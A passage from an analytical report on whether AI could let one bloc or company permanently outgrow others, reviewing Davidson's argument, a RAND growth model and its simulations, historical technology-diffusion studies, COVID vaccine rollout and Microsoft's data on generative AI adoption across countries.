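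The Y in this equation is total output, so a populous poor country could outgrow a small rich one. Small countries now make up for their size by trading, so Davidson applies the argument to trading blocs instead of single countries. If all other countries traded with one another, their combined economy, with 75% of world output, would outgrow America's, with 25%. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

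Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, a 25 to 75 split would become 200 to 75, giving the United States 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

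No bloc, however, produces everything it needs. If the United States lost access to ASML's chip-printing machines, it would have to develop its own. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But the United States would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and at very high growth rates it could recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

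Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. A follower can take apart a robot it has bought, or train its own models on the output of a model it rents. Blocking this would be costly for the leader's companies and unpopular with citizens who value open trade. Davidson thinks such blocking would be most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power and had obedient AIs running the government and the economy might also try it.

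If Davidson is right, a region's prospects would depend a good deal on which bloc it belonged to. Even members of the leading bloc might later be left behind, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. A poor member with little to offer would be most at risk. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or a binding commitment could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop parts of its own country from breaking away.

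Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought such fast growth unlikely, expecting physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, but now considers it more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first.

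### Making a lead permanent in space

Davidson was looking for an economic route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious route is military, but a country might also get there by outgrowing the others or settling space first, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

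Claims in space could outlast the technological lead that made them possible, so other countries would have good reason to resist. If they did, a country with 60% of world output might get no more than 60% of the new resources. But the leading country might weaken their resistance with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

Whether a lead lasts depends a lot on how fast the leader's industry grows. Forethought estimates that capturing all of the sun's energy could raise output about a billionfold, or 30 doublings. That would take 30 years at one doubling a year, which gives followers time to join in, but only seven months at one doubling a week. A leader could claim resources long before using them, but followers who caught up would have little reason to respect claims on empty space. They would find it much harder to dislodge a country that already ran most of the solar system's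 industry.

### How the RAND model works

Davidson's equation leaves out the copying that might hold the leader back. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, includes both copying and self-reinforcement in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in a strategically relevant time. The term refers to economic strength, which a country might or might not use to dominate others. The advantage is not necessarily permanent, since a large enough shock could end it.

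The model follows three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and energy. All are logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap y is simply x + z. The gaps change each year as follows:

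**change in x = φ + λ₁x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)**

**change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)**

**change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h**

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ measures how a gap's size affects its own growth. A negative λ means the gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. A λ₁ of −0.14, for example, would by itself halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion.

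The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. The leader learns from using its AI (β), and better AI is used more widely (ρ). Extra income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ).

When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, the gaps close only if

**λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ**

If the sum of λ₁ and λ₂ is positive, self-reinforcement outweighs catching up and the lead grows. The lead also grows if βρ is larger than λ₁λ₂, because use then improves the technology, and better technology spreads its use, faster than the follower can catch up. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It can widen the gap between the blocs even if λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, so the lead can grow without an intelligence explosion.

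In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and leads fade quickly. Both λ₁ and λ₂ are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The gap closes because the sum of the λs is negative (−0.5) and their product (0.0625) is well above βρ (0.005). In another case, the "development flywheel", λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, which means fairly quick catch-up, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The sum of the λs is still negative (−0.4), but their product (0.04) is far below βρ (0.81), so the lead grows.

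As its lead in deployment grows, the leader eventually runs short of hardware. It can then learn only from the AI that its hardware can run, so its lead grows only if it turns extra income into extra hardware fast enough. The test λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ then replaces λ₁λ₂ > βρ. Stability has other requirements too, which all three cases below meet. In the table, a positive number means that the gap closes.

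| Case | λ₁λ₂ − βρ, hardware plentiful | λ₁(λ₃ + μ) − βμ, hardware short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0575 | 0.0595 | Gap closes |
| Stable gap | −0.0575 | 0.005 | Gap grows until hardware runs short, then closes very slowly |
| Development flywheel | −0.77 | −0.07 | Gap grows, but more slowly once hardware runs short |

With Sytsma's values for the "stable gap" case, the slowest-shrinking part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve. Such a gap is transient in the model, but people in the following bloc might not be able to tell it from a persistent one.

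### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In many other runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. A leader that rich could spend a tenth of one year's income on hardware, an amount equal to the follower's entire output over ten years.

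| Head start | Runs with a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs with a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. Slow investment mostly delayed the divergence.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) involved an intelligence explosion, meaning a positive λ₁. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In another 80, the leader pulled ahead more slowly by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two relied on the development flywheel alone, because fast deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage.

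The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% of the total, counted as divergent because their equations were unstable, but after 20 years the leader in these runs was on average only about 30% richer than the follower. Four runs in five therefore counted as divergent, but not all of them ended in dominance.

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. At its strongest, it prevented the gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. In the explosion runs where it failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. "Ecosystem containment", which uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries, prevented the gap in 19% of runs without an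 explosion and less than 1% of those with one. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the explosion runs if it began soon enough.

The policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion largely because of how Sytsma modeled them. The strongest denial policy lowers λ₁ by 0.06, but λ₁ can be as high as 0.5 in the explosive runs, so it usually stays positive and the lead keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that stopped the leader's AI research would do far better. The good results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose a denial policy only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed.

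### How much the RAND results can show

The shares of runs depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of real-world outcomes. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive. Since λ₂ was always negative, every positive λ₁ made λ₁λ₂ negative, and the run failed the stability test. The sampling ranges alone therefore made well over half of the runs unstable.

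Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ₁, about 78% reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λ₁, about 5% did, and more than half converged. The model's forecast therefore depends mostly on how likely its user already thinks an intelligence explosion of this kind (a positive λ₁) is. A user who puts that chance at 10% would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs, while one who puts it at 90% would expect a gap that large in about 70%.

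The upper limit of 0.5 for λ₁ comes from a rough calculation. Software progress now doubles the effective computing power of AI about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated AI research makes this progress four times as fast, adding three times the current rate, and that only the leader has it. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. That gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year. Nobody has measured the share that stays with the leader, and it depends on how fast copying would be, which is the point in dispute.

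The model also misapplies this number. The calculation estimates how much the gap would grow each year, but the model uses the result as λ₁, which it multiplies by the existing gap, x. The two growth rates match only when x is 1, which is when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. At a twentyfold gap, x is about 3, so the lead grows about three times as fast in the model as in the estimate used to justify λ₁.

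Sytsma makes clear that the ranges for learning from use and for the effect of quality on deployment are also guesses. Both β and ρ run from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. When λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, their product cannot exceed about 0.11. With plentiful hardware, then, most runs would diverge even without an intelligence explosion. Shortages of chips and electricity are a large part of what keeps the blocs together.

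The parameters also stay constant however wide the gap becomes. In Lucas's formula, by contrast, a follower grows faster the further behind it is, and one a hundredfold behind would grow about 22 times as fast as the leader. Sytsma accepts that such an effect would make divergence less common and would leave a very large but finite gap instead of one that grows forever. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes would instead expect distance to weaken the follower. The history of catch-up does not show which effect would be stronger at a hundredfold gap in AI, because the countries furthest behind have had such mixed results. The equations also set no ceiling on technology, so the leader never stalls at a limit while the follower catches up.

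Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly. This fits AGI but not the years before it. While some work still needs people, each additional AI system adds less to output, and the feedback loops that run through deployment are weaker. In an appendix that relaxes the assumption of perfect replacement, a decisive advantage can still arise, but its timing changes. Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. A leader that lost control of its AI might lose its economic lead, or its rival might suffer too.

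Trade is probably the model's most important omission for a study of world regions. Each bloc makes a single good, and there is no explicit trade in goods or AI services. The follower copies the leader's technology at a fixed rate and cannot rent the leader's AI. The leader also does not need the follower's factories and raw materials, whereas Davidson's case for wide diffusion depends on that need. Sytsma acknowledges that exports of AI-intensive products could benefit both sides, although they might also weaken the follower's incentive to build its own industry.

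The model has only two blocs, so it is also of little use for studying countries that belong to neither. Most of Africa, Latin America and South Asia would choose between suppliers. If the blocs competed for their business, these countries might get good AI cheaply even while one bloc pulled far ahead of the other.

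## What earlier technologies did to the gaps between countries

The growth models leave open how long a follower country waits for a new technology and how much it then uses that technology. Economists have estimated both for the main technologies of the past two centuries, from cotton-spinning machines to the internet.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Even leading countries had a lag by this measure, so a follower's delay behind the leader is the difference between their lags.

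Few countries recorded when they got their first telephone or lorry. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred the date from later statistics, such as the number of telephones in use or the tonnes of steel produced. In simplified form, they fitted this curve to each technology in each country:

**log of use = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)**

Here t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term makes use grow quickly at first and then more slowly, adding about c/5 a year five years after arrival but only c/50 a year after fifty. If growth in the number of telephones in a country is slowing sharply, telephones probably arrived there recently. The full version also accounts for income, because richer people buy more of most things.

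In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn obtained precise and plausible estimates of adoption lags for two-thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs with enough data. These estimates exclude countries that never adopted a given technology, so the true average delay is probably longer.

Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for only 18%, so a new technology could spread much faster than its predecessors. Newer technologies arrived sooner throughout the two centuries, so the speed-up began long before digital networks. The lags also fell sharply in Japan, and later in the East Asian "tigers", while those countries were catching up. But Comin and Hobijn concluded only that the timing of adoption explains at least a quarter of the income differences between countries, which leaves much of those differences unexplained.

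### Arrival and intensity of use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates when each technology arrived in a country and how intensively the country used it, for 25 technologies and 139 countries. A longer lag shifts a country's curve to the right, while a lower intensity of use shifts it down (through the term a in the equation above), so a country with low intensity stays below the others however long it has had the technology.

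The average lag was 42 years. Intensity in the average country was 47% of the level in Western countries, including Japan. The intensity estimate allows for the effect of income on demand, so the gap does not simply reflect poor people buying fewer cars.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 years | 83 |
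| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |

Comin and Mestieri then fitted trends to the estimates. For a technology invented in 1820, the trends give a lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, they give about 11 and 14 years. The extra wait outside the West shrank from 42 years to about three. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level to about 24%.

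The trend in intensity fits the data much less closely than the trend in lags. The date of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the gap is wider for cars than for the internet, which was invented a century later. Still, Comin and Mestieri found a decline in every alternative version of the estimates they tried, at between 0.4% and 0.9% for each later year of invention.

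### How much of the income gap this explains

Comin and Mestieri's model turns the two gaps into a difference in income. In the long run,

**income ratio = e^(gL) × (1 ÷ I)^(1/0.7)**

The first factor is the effect of the lag, as before, where L is the follower's extra delay. In the second factor, I is the follower's intensity of use as a share of the leader's. Halving intensity cuts income by more than half, because a less productive economy also makes fewer of the goods used in further production. The first three rows below use their estimates, and the last row adds explosive growth.

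| Case | Leader's growth | Extra lag | Intensity of use | Effect of lag | Effect of intensity | Long-run income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before industrialisation | 0.2% | 42 years | 55% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Growth speeds up, nothing else changes | 2% | 42 years | 55% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Technologies of 1983 | 2% | 3 years | 24% | 1.06 | 7.5 | 8 |
| The same, with explosive growth | 30% | 3 years | 24% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 19 |

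In the third row, the lag hardly matters, but the income gap is wider than ever because followers use the technology they have much less. So a new technology can reach every country within a few years and still leave most of them far behind. The last row shows that a three-year lag would matter again if AI made the leader grow fast enough.

Real economies approach these ratios slowly, because a new technology takes decades to become a large part of output. Comin and Mestieri therefore simulated the path from the Industrial Revolution to 2000. Western incomes relative to the rest grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000 in the simulation, compared with 3.9 in reality, so they attribute about 75% of the divergence to technology diffusion. Comparing average growth rates instead gives 80%. The simulated income ratio for 2000 is 7.4, close to the actual 7.2, but this is partly because the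 simulated gap in 1820 is too wide, at 2.5 instead of 1.9.

They also ran the simulation with each of the two trends switched off in turn. When intensity stayed at its pre-industrial level, the faster fall in lags outside the West returned relative incomes almost to their 1820 level by 2000. When lags stayed constant and intensity diverged, the income gap grew by a factor of 3.5. Lags account for about half of the simulated divergence in the 19th century, and the widening gap in intensity accounts for the divergence in the 20th.

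This accounting does not show why poor countries used technology less. Bad government, for example, could have both kept a country poor and discouraged its firms from buying machines.

### Why use stayed low

Comin and Mestieri had little success explaining the trend. Later inventions did not need more capital than earlier ones, so cost alone does not explain it. Geography has not changed, and the quality of institutions has converged. Their model represents the obstacles as taxes on using a technology, which could stand for lobbying by threatened industries, poor access to credit or a lack of roads for cars.

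In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (2014), Comin suggests that poor countries lack the knowledge to make full use of new technologies. Firms find profitable uses for a new technology by drawing on their experience with the one before it, and workers learn it on the job or in schools that already teach something similar. Adopting one technology therefore makes the next easier to adopt. For the same reason, Comin thinks countries rarely leapfrog older technologies. Poor countries have found impressive uses for mobile phones, such as sending money, but rich countries have found even more. However, the evidence that knowledge explains the gap is mostly that other explanations fit badly.

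In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the same method to more recent data on 31 technologies. They found that the gap in intensity of use widened for technologies invented before 1990 and has narrowed for those invented since. They estimate that developing economies use 3G mobile networks about as intensively as advanced economies do, and 4G about 35% more intensively.

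However, the only technologies invented since 1990 that Fink and colleagues include are three generations of mobile network, which they measured by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not those people own a phone. Their estimates of intensity for mobile phones and the internet are only about 43% and 44% of the advanced-economy level. The reversal is therefore good evidence that companies now build networks almost everywhere, but weak evidence that people use them equally.

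The newest equipment also tends to reach poor regions later. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* reports that 12% of Africans and 74% of Europeans had access to 5G in 2023. Technologies that need new infrastructure still spread slowly, and solar panels took more than half a century to reach a significant share of the market. The generative AI systems released since 2022 could use the existing internet, and ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release.

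Technologies sometimes spread faster in countries that adopt them later. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa. WIPO attributes the difference partly to South Africa's simpler approval process. It presumably also helped that American growers had already shown that the crop worked.

A follower might also catch up in each technology without ever catching up overall. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was faster for technologies developed since 1925, but a follower would still need years to close most of a gap, and AI companies replace their best models every few months. To catch up overall, the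 follower would need what it learns from one model to carry over to the next.

### The turn in incomes since the 1990s

Countries' incomes diverged for most of the period that these studies cover. Lant Pritchett's *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) estimated that between 1870 and 1990 the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes grew about fivefold, and the absolute difference between the richest country and all the others grew about tenfold (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time*, 2018).

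The trend reversed around when Pritchett's data ended. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) reports that poorer countries have been catching up since the mid-1990s, "albeit slowly". "Unconditional" means that poorer countries grew faster on average, without adjusting for their schooling, policies or institutions.

Comin and Mestieri's simulation does not reproduce this catch-up: in the year 2000, its non-Western economies are still growing about half a percentage point more slowly than its Western ones. Either something other than technology drove the catch-up, or follower countries had begun to use technology better than the long-run trend implied. Fink and colleagues note that intensity of technology use and incomes began to converge at about the same time, but they do not claim that one caused the other.

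Economists also disagree about what caused the convergence. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian attribute it mainly to faster growth in developing countries, whereas *Converging to Convergence*, by Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You, attributes it partly to slower growth at the frontier. The convergence would be more likely to survive an AI boom if it came from developing countries' own improvement.

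In a comment on Kremer, Willis and You, Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina objected that simple comparisons of this kind leave out lasting differences between countries. If each country is heading for its own level of income, poor countries can grow faster for a time without all moving toward the rich countries' level. The recent narrowing still happened, but the objection weakens the case for expecting it to continue.

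It is also unclear whether the catch-up has continued since the pandemic and will continue through the "lost decade" that the World Bank fears. Even if convergence resumes, about 30 years of slow catch-up is a short period compared with the more than a century of divergence that preceded it.

### Technological leads that lasted for centuries

Some technological differences are far older than the Industrial Revolution. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) scored the societies that occupied the territory of today's countries on the technologies they had in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500. For the two earlier dates, they asked 12 basic questions, such as whether people had writing, wheeled vehicles or iron. For 1500, before European colonisation, they used 24 technologies, including paper, steel, the magnetic compass and ocean-going ships.

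Countries that had more of these technologies in 1500 tend to be richer today and to use more modern technology. The link is much stronger when Comin and colleagues score each country by the technology its present inhabitants' ancestors had, wherever they lived. Australia's score then reflects mainly the technology of Europe in 1500. Scores for 1000 BC predict those for AD 0, which predict those for 1500, but the scores for the two earlier dates don't reliably predict income today.

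| Region | 1000 BC | AD 0 | AD 1500 | Recent decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

A score of 1 means having every technology on the list, except in the last column, where it means using ten modern technologies as heavily as the United States. The scores are therefore better for comparing regions at each date than for measuring progress over time. The last column uses data from 1970 to 2002, so it misses most of China's recent rise. Western Europe, China and the Middle East stayed near the top for 2,500 years, but their order changed. Western Europe was behind the other two in 1000 BC and ahead of both by 1500.

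Comin and colleagues explain the persistence by arguing that experience with old technologies helps with new ones. Medieval clockmakers, for instance, developed skills that people later used to build precision machinery for factories. The persistence remained when they compared sectors within each country, a comparison that removes the effect of anything that holds back the whole country, such as bad government. This result supports Comin's later argument about knowledge and suggests that an early lead in AI could carry over to whatever technology comes next.

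Other researchers doubt how much can be learned from such long-run correlations. Neighbouring countries resemble one another, so data on a hundred countries may contain far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, reanalysed 30 studies that trace present conditions to the distant past. When they accounted better for geography, only two studies still had an effect significant at the usual 5% level. They stress that the effects might still be real, since the data are too weak to settle the question.

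*Another, Simpler Look* challenges Comin and colleagues more directly. It compares up to eleven regions over as much as ten thousand years and finds that their ranking stays fairly stable only for limited periods. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *How Nations Get Ahead*, Comin and colleagues caution that their results do not predict the future, because technology now spreads much faster.

The largest changes in rank also give lagging countries little reason to expect to catch up. Australia and New Zealand went from having almost none of the listed technologies in 1500 to using modern ones heavily, but mainly because Europeans settled there and displaced the existing inhabitants, so that gap was not transient by the definition used here.

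### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines were invented very fast, and the whole world wanted them at once. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. On 8 December, eleven months later, Britain gave the first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial. The first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, a lag of about eleven weeks measured by first arrival.

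At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. By 2023, coverage in low-income countries had risen to about a third, a level that high-income countries had passed in the spring of 2021. It then largely stopped rising, while coverage in high-income countries was about 80%.

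At first the obstacle was supply. Rich governments had ordered far more than their share before regulators approved any vaccine, and few factories elsewhere could make the new mRNA vaccines. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, but when infections surged in India in March 2021, the country held back exports until late that year. Many of the doses rich countries then donated arrived close to expiry.

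By 2022 doses were plentiful, and the obstacles were mostly inside the receiving countries. Clinics lacked staff, transport and freezers, and some vaccines had to be kept extremely cold. Demand had also weakened. Many people had already had the disease, and some distrusted the vaccines. Populations were young, and health ministries had other urgent problems, such as malaria and measles.

Upper-middle-income countries caught up with rich ones in vaccination coverage. China, which accounts for much of that group, had developed its own vaccines. The gap therefore closed for countries that could make or buy vaccines and organise a mass campaign, but stayed open for the poorest. Later doses could not make up for the delay, since many people had died in the meantime.

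The vaccines also suggest that followers can lack things other than skill in using a technology. People need no training to receive an injection, and nurses need very little to give one. The number of people vaccinated depended on how many doses were produced, who got them first, how well they could be transported, and whether people were willing to take them.

### What a self-installing technology would change

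None of the technologies in these studies could teach its users or improve the local conditions in which it was used, so the historical averages cannot rule out that superintelligence would spread evenly. They are only evidence of the obstacles it would have to overcome.

If Comin is right that low intensity of use comes mainly from missing knowledge, an AI able to do skilled work anywhere could raise a follower's intensity from 24% of the leader's level towards 100%. Reaching 100% would cut the ratio in the last row of the income table above from 19 to 2.5. The three-year lag would account for all of the remaining gap, which would be transient if growth eventually reached a ceiling.

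But if intensity is low because of weak infrastructure or protected industries, knowledge alone would raise intensity much less. In early 2021, an AI could have planned a vaccination campaign for every district in Africa, but it could not have made India resume vaccine exports. It might have helped more in 2022, when the difficulties were largely organisational.

History is also a poor guide to growth as fast as AI might bring, because no country has ever tried to follow a leader growing at 30% a year. The one comparable shock is the Industrial Revolution, when growth in the leading economies rose about tenfold. Incomes in different countries then diverged for well over a century, even though new machines took less and less time to reach other countries.

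## Measurements of AI use and access across countries

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has had users almost everywhere since late 2022, so researchers can now measure its spread directly. In the broadest series, Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, that share was 28.8% in the Global North (rich industrial countries) and 16.2% in the Global South (developing countries).

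### How Microsoft counts AI users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They start with Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share diagnostic data, and find the share of users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They then scale this up to the whole working-age population:

**AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor**

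The mobile factor comes from each country's ratio of phone to computer web traffic. The final step subtracts people who were counted twice. This assumes that whether someone uses AI on a phone is unrelated to whether they use it on a computer.

Suppose 40% of a country's Microsoft users use AI, half its people have a computer, and web traffic splits evenly between phones and computers. Then 20% of people use AI on a computer and 20% use it on a phone. The total is 36% if the two are unrelated, because 4% of people do both, but 20% if the same people do both. Misra and colleagues accept that people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, but expect this to inflate their estimates only slightly.

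The estimates are roughest for the poorest countries. Misra and colleagues rescale the number of computers per person so that the country with the fewest gets a value of 0.1, because its real figure would give an implausibly low estimate. They also lack enough data for many African countries, so they put Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda and four others into a single East African group. These figures therefore can't show whether, for example, Tanzania is catching up while Sudan is not. Data are also limited for Russia and Iran, and partly for China.

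In parts of Europe, most people refuse to share their data. Where fewer users than average opt in, Misra and colleagues blend the country's own figure with the world average. A country with half the average opt-in rate gets an estimate halfway between the two. Since Europeans use AI more than most people do, this probably understates both their use and the gap between North and South.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that a single visit to any of 19 AI tools is enough to count someone as a user. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish people who tried AI once from those who work with it all day. The series includes tools made by Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft observes their use mainly on Windows computers and tablets, so it could easily miss an assistant built into a messaging app on a phone.

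### Whether the gap is widening

The first two rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the third comes from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The fourth comes from a September 2026 report of Microsoft's figures on the Thai news site RYT9.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
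| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South, which Microsoft calls a widening divide, has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Over the whole period, the share of users grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Microsoft writes that adoption in the North grew more than twice as fast in early 2026, based on a rise of 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.3 in the South. Relative to each region's earlier share, those rises were 11% and 9%. In the latest quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, but the difference could be due to rounding.

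The gap in percentage points would widen at this stage even if everyone in both regions ended up using AI. The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. If the South is on the same curve as the North, a fixed number of years behind, then starting from the latest figures the gap would grow to about 18 points, when 59% of people in the North and 41% in the South used AI, and would then shrink to nothing. A gap that grows from 10 points to 13 therefore doesn't show whether the divergence is transient.

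A better test uses the odds, meaning the number of users divided by the number of non-users. If the South is following the same logistic S-curve as the North, only later, the North's odds stay a fixed multiple of the South's. The multiple was 1.97 in the first half of 2025 and 2.09 in the second quarter of 2026, so the South has fallen further behind than it would have on the same curve. The change is small, covers little more than a year and depends on rough estimates, so it is weak evidence of a persistent gap.

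A crude estimate from these figures also puts the South about three years behind the North. In the spring of 2026, the South had not yet reached the North's early 2025 level of 22.9%. If it keeps adding 0.8 points a quarter, it will get there in mid-2028, a little over three years after the North. Assuming an S-shaped curve instead also gives about three years. This lag is close to the extra delay that Comin and Mestieri's trends give for technologies invented in 1983.

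### Countries that do not fit the pattern

Richer countries generally use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that the gap widens sharply among countries with a GDP per person below $20,000.

AI use in the United States is well below what the country's income would suggest. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest data, puts the US adoption rate at 33.0% of the working-age population, which ranks 21st. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, while Ireland, France and Norway are close to 50%. The gap in adoption between the Emirates and the United States is more than three times the gap between North and South.

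The United States leads in making AI but not in using it. The Council of Economic Advisers compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and sees clear leaders on these measures. Microsoft agrees that the United States leads in AI infrastructure and in building the most advanced models, but finds that this does not by itself make people use AI. Many of the measures the Council tracks double every few months, whereas the share of the world's population using AI would take more than three years to double at its recent pace.

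Misra and colleagues noticed in 2025 that most high-income countries had rates between 25% and 45%, and suggested a possible ceiling under present conditions. Several of these countries have since passed 45%, so any ceiling is probably higher than that. A ceiling would affect the forecast above, because the gap closes only if the South's ceiling is as high as the North's.

AI use has grown fastest in Asia. Microsoft found that 12 of the 15 economies where it grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were Asian. The number of users per person rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan, compared with 20% in the North as a whole. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to AI models getting better at local languages. On the Korean university entrance exam, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

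South Korea's rise had other causes too. The government was pushing AI into schools and public services, and in April 2025 a craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of Studio Ghibli introduced millions of Koreans to ChatGPT. Still, the improvement in Korean is an example of AI removing an obstacle to its own spread, because GPT-5 was better at Korean than its predecessors without any Korean firm or ministry having to do anything.

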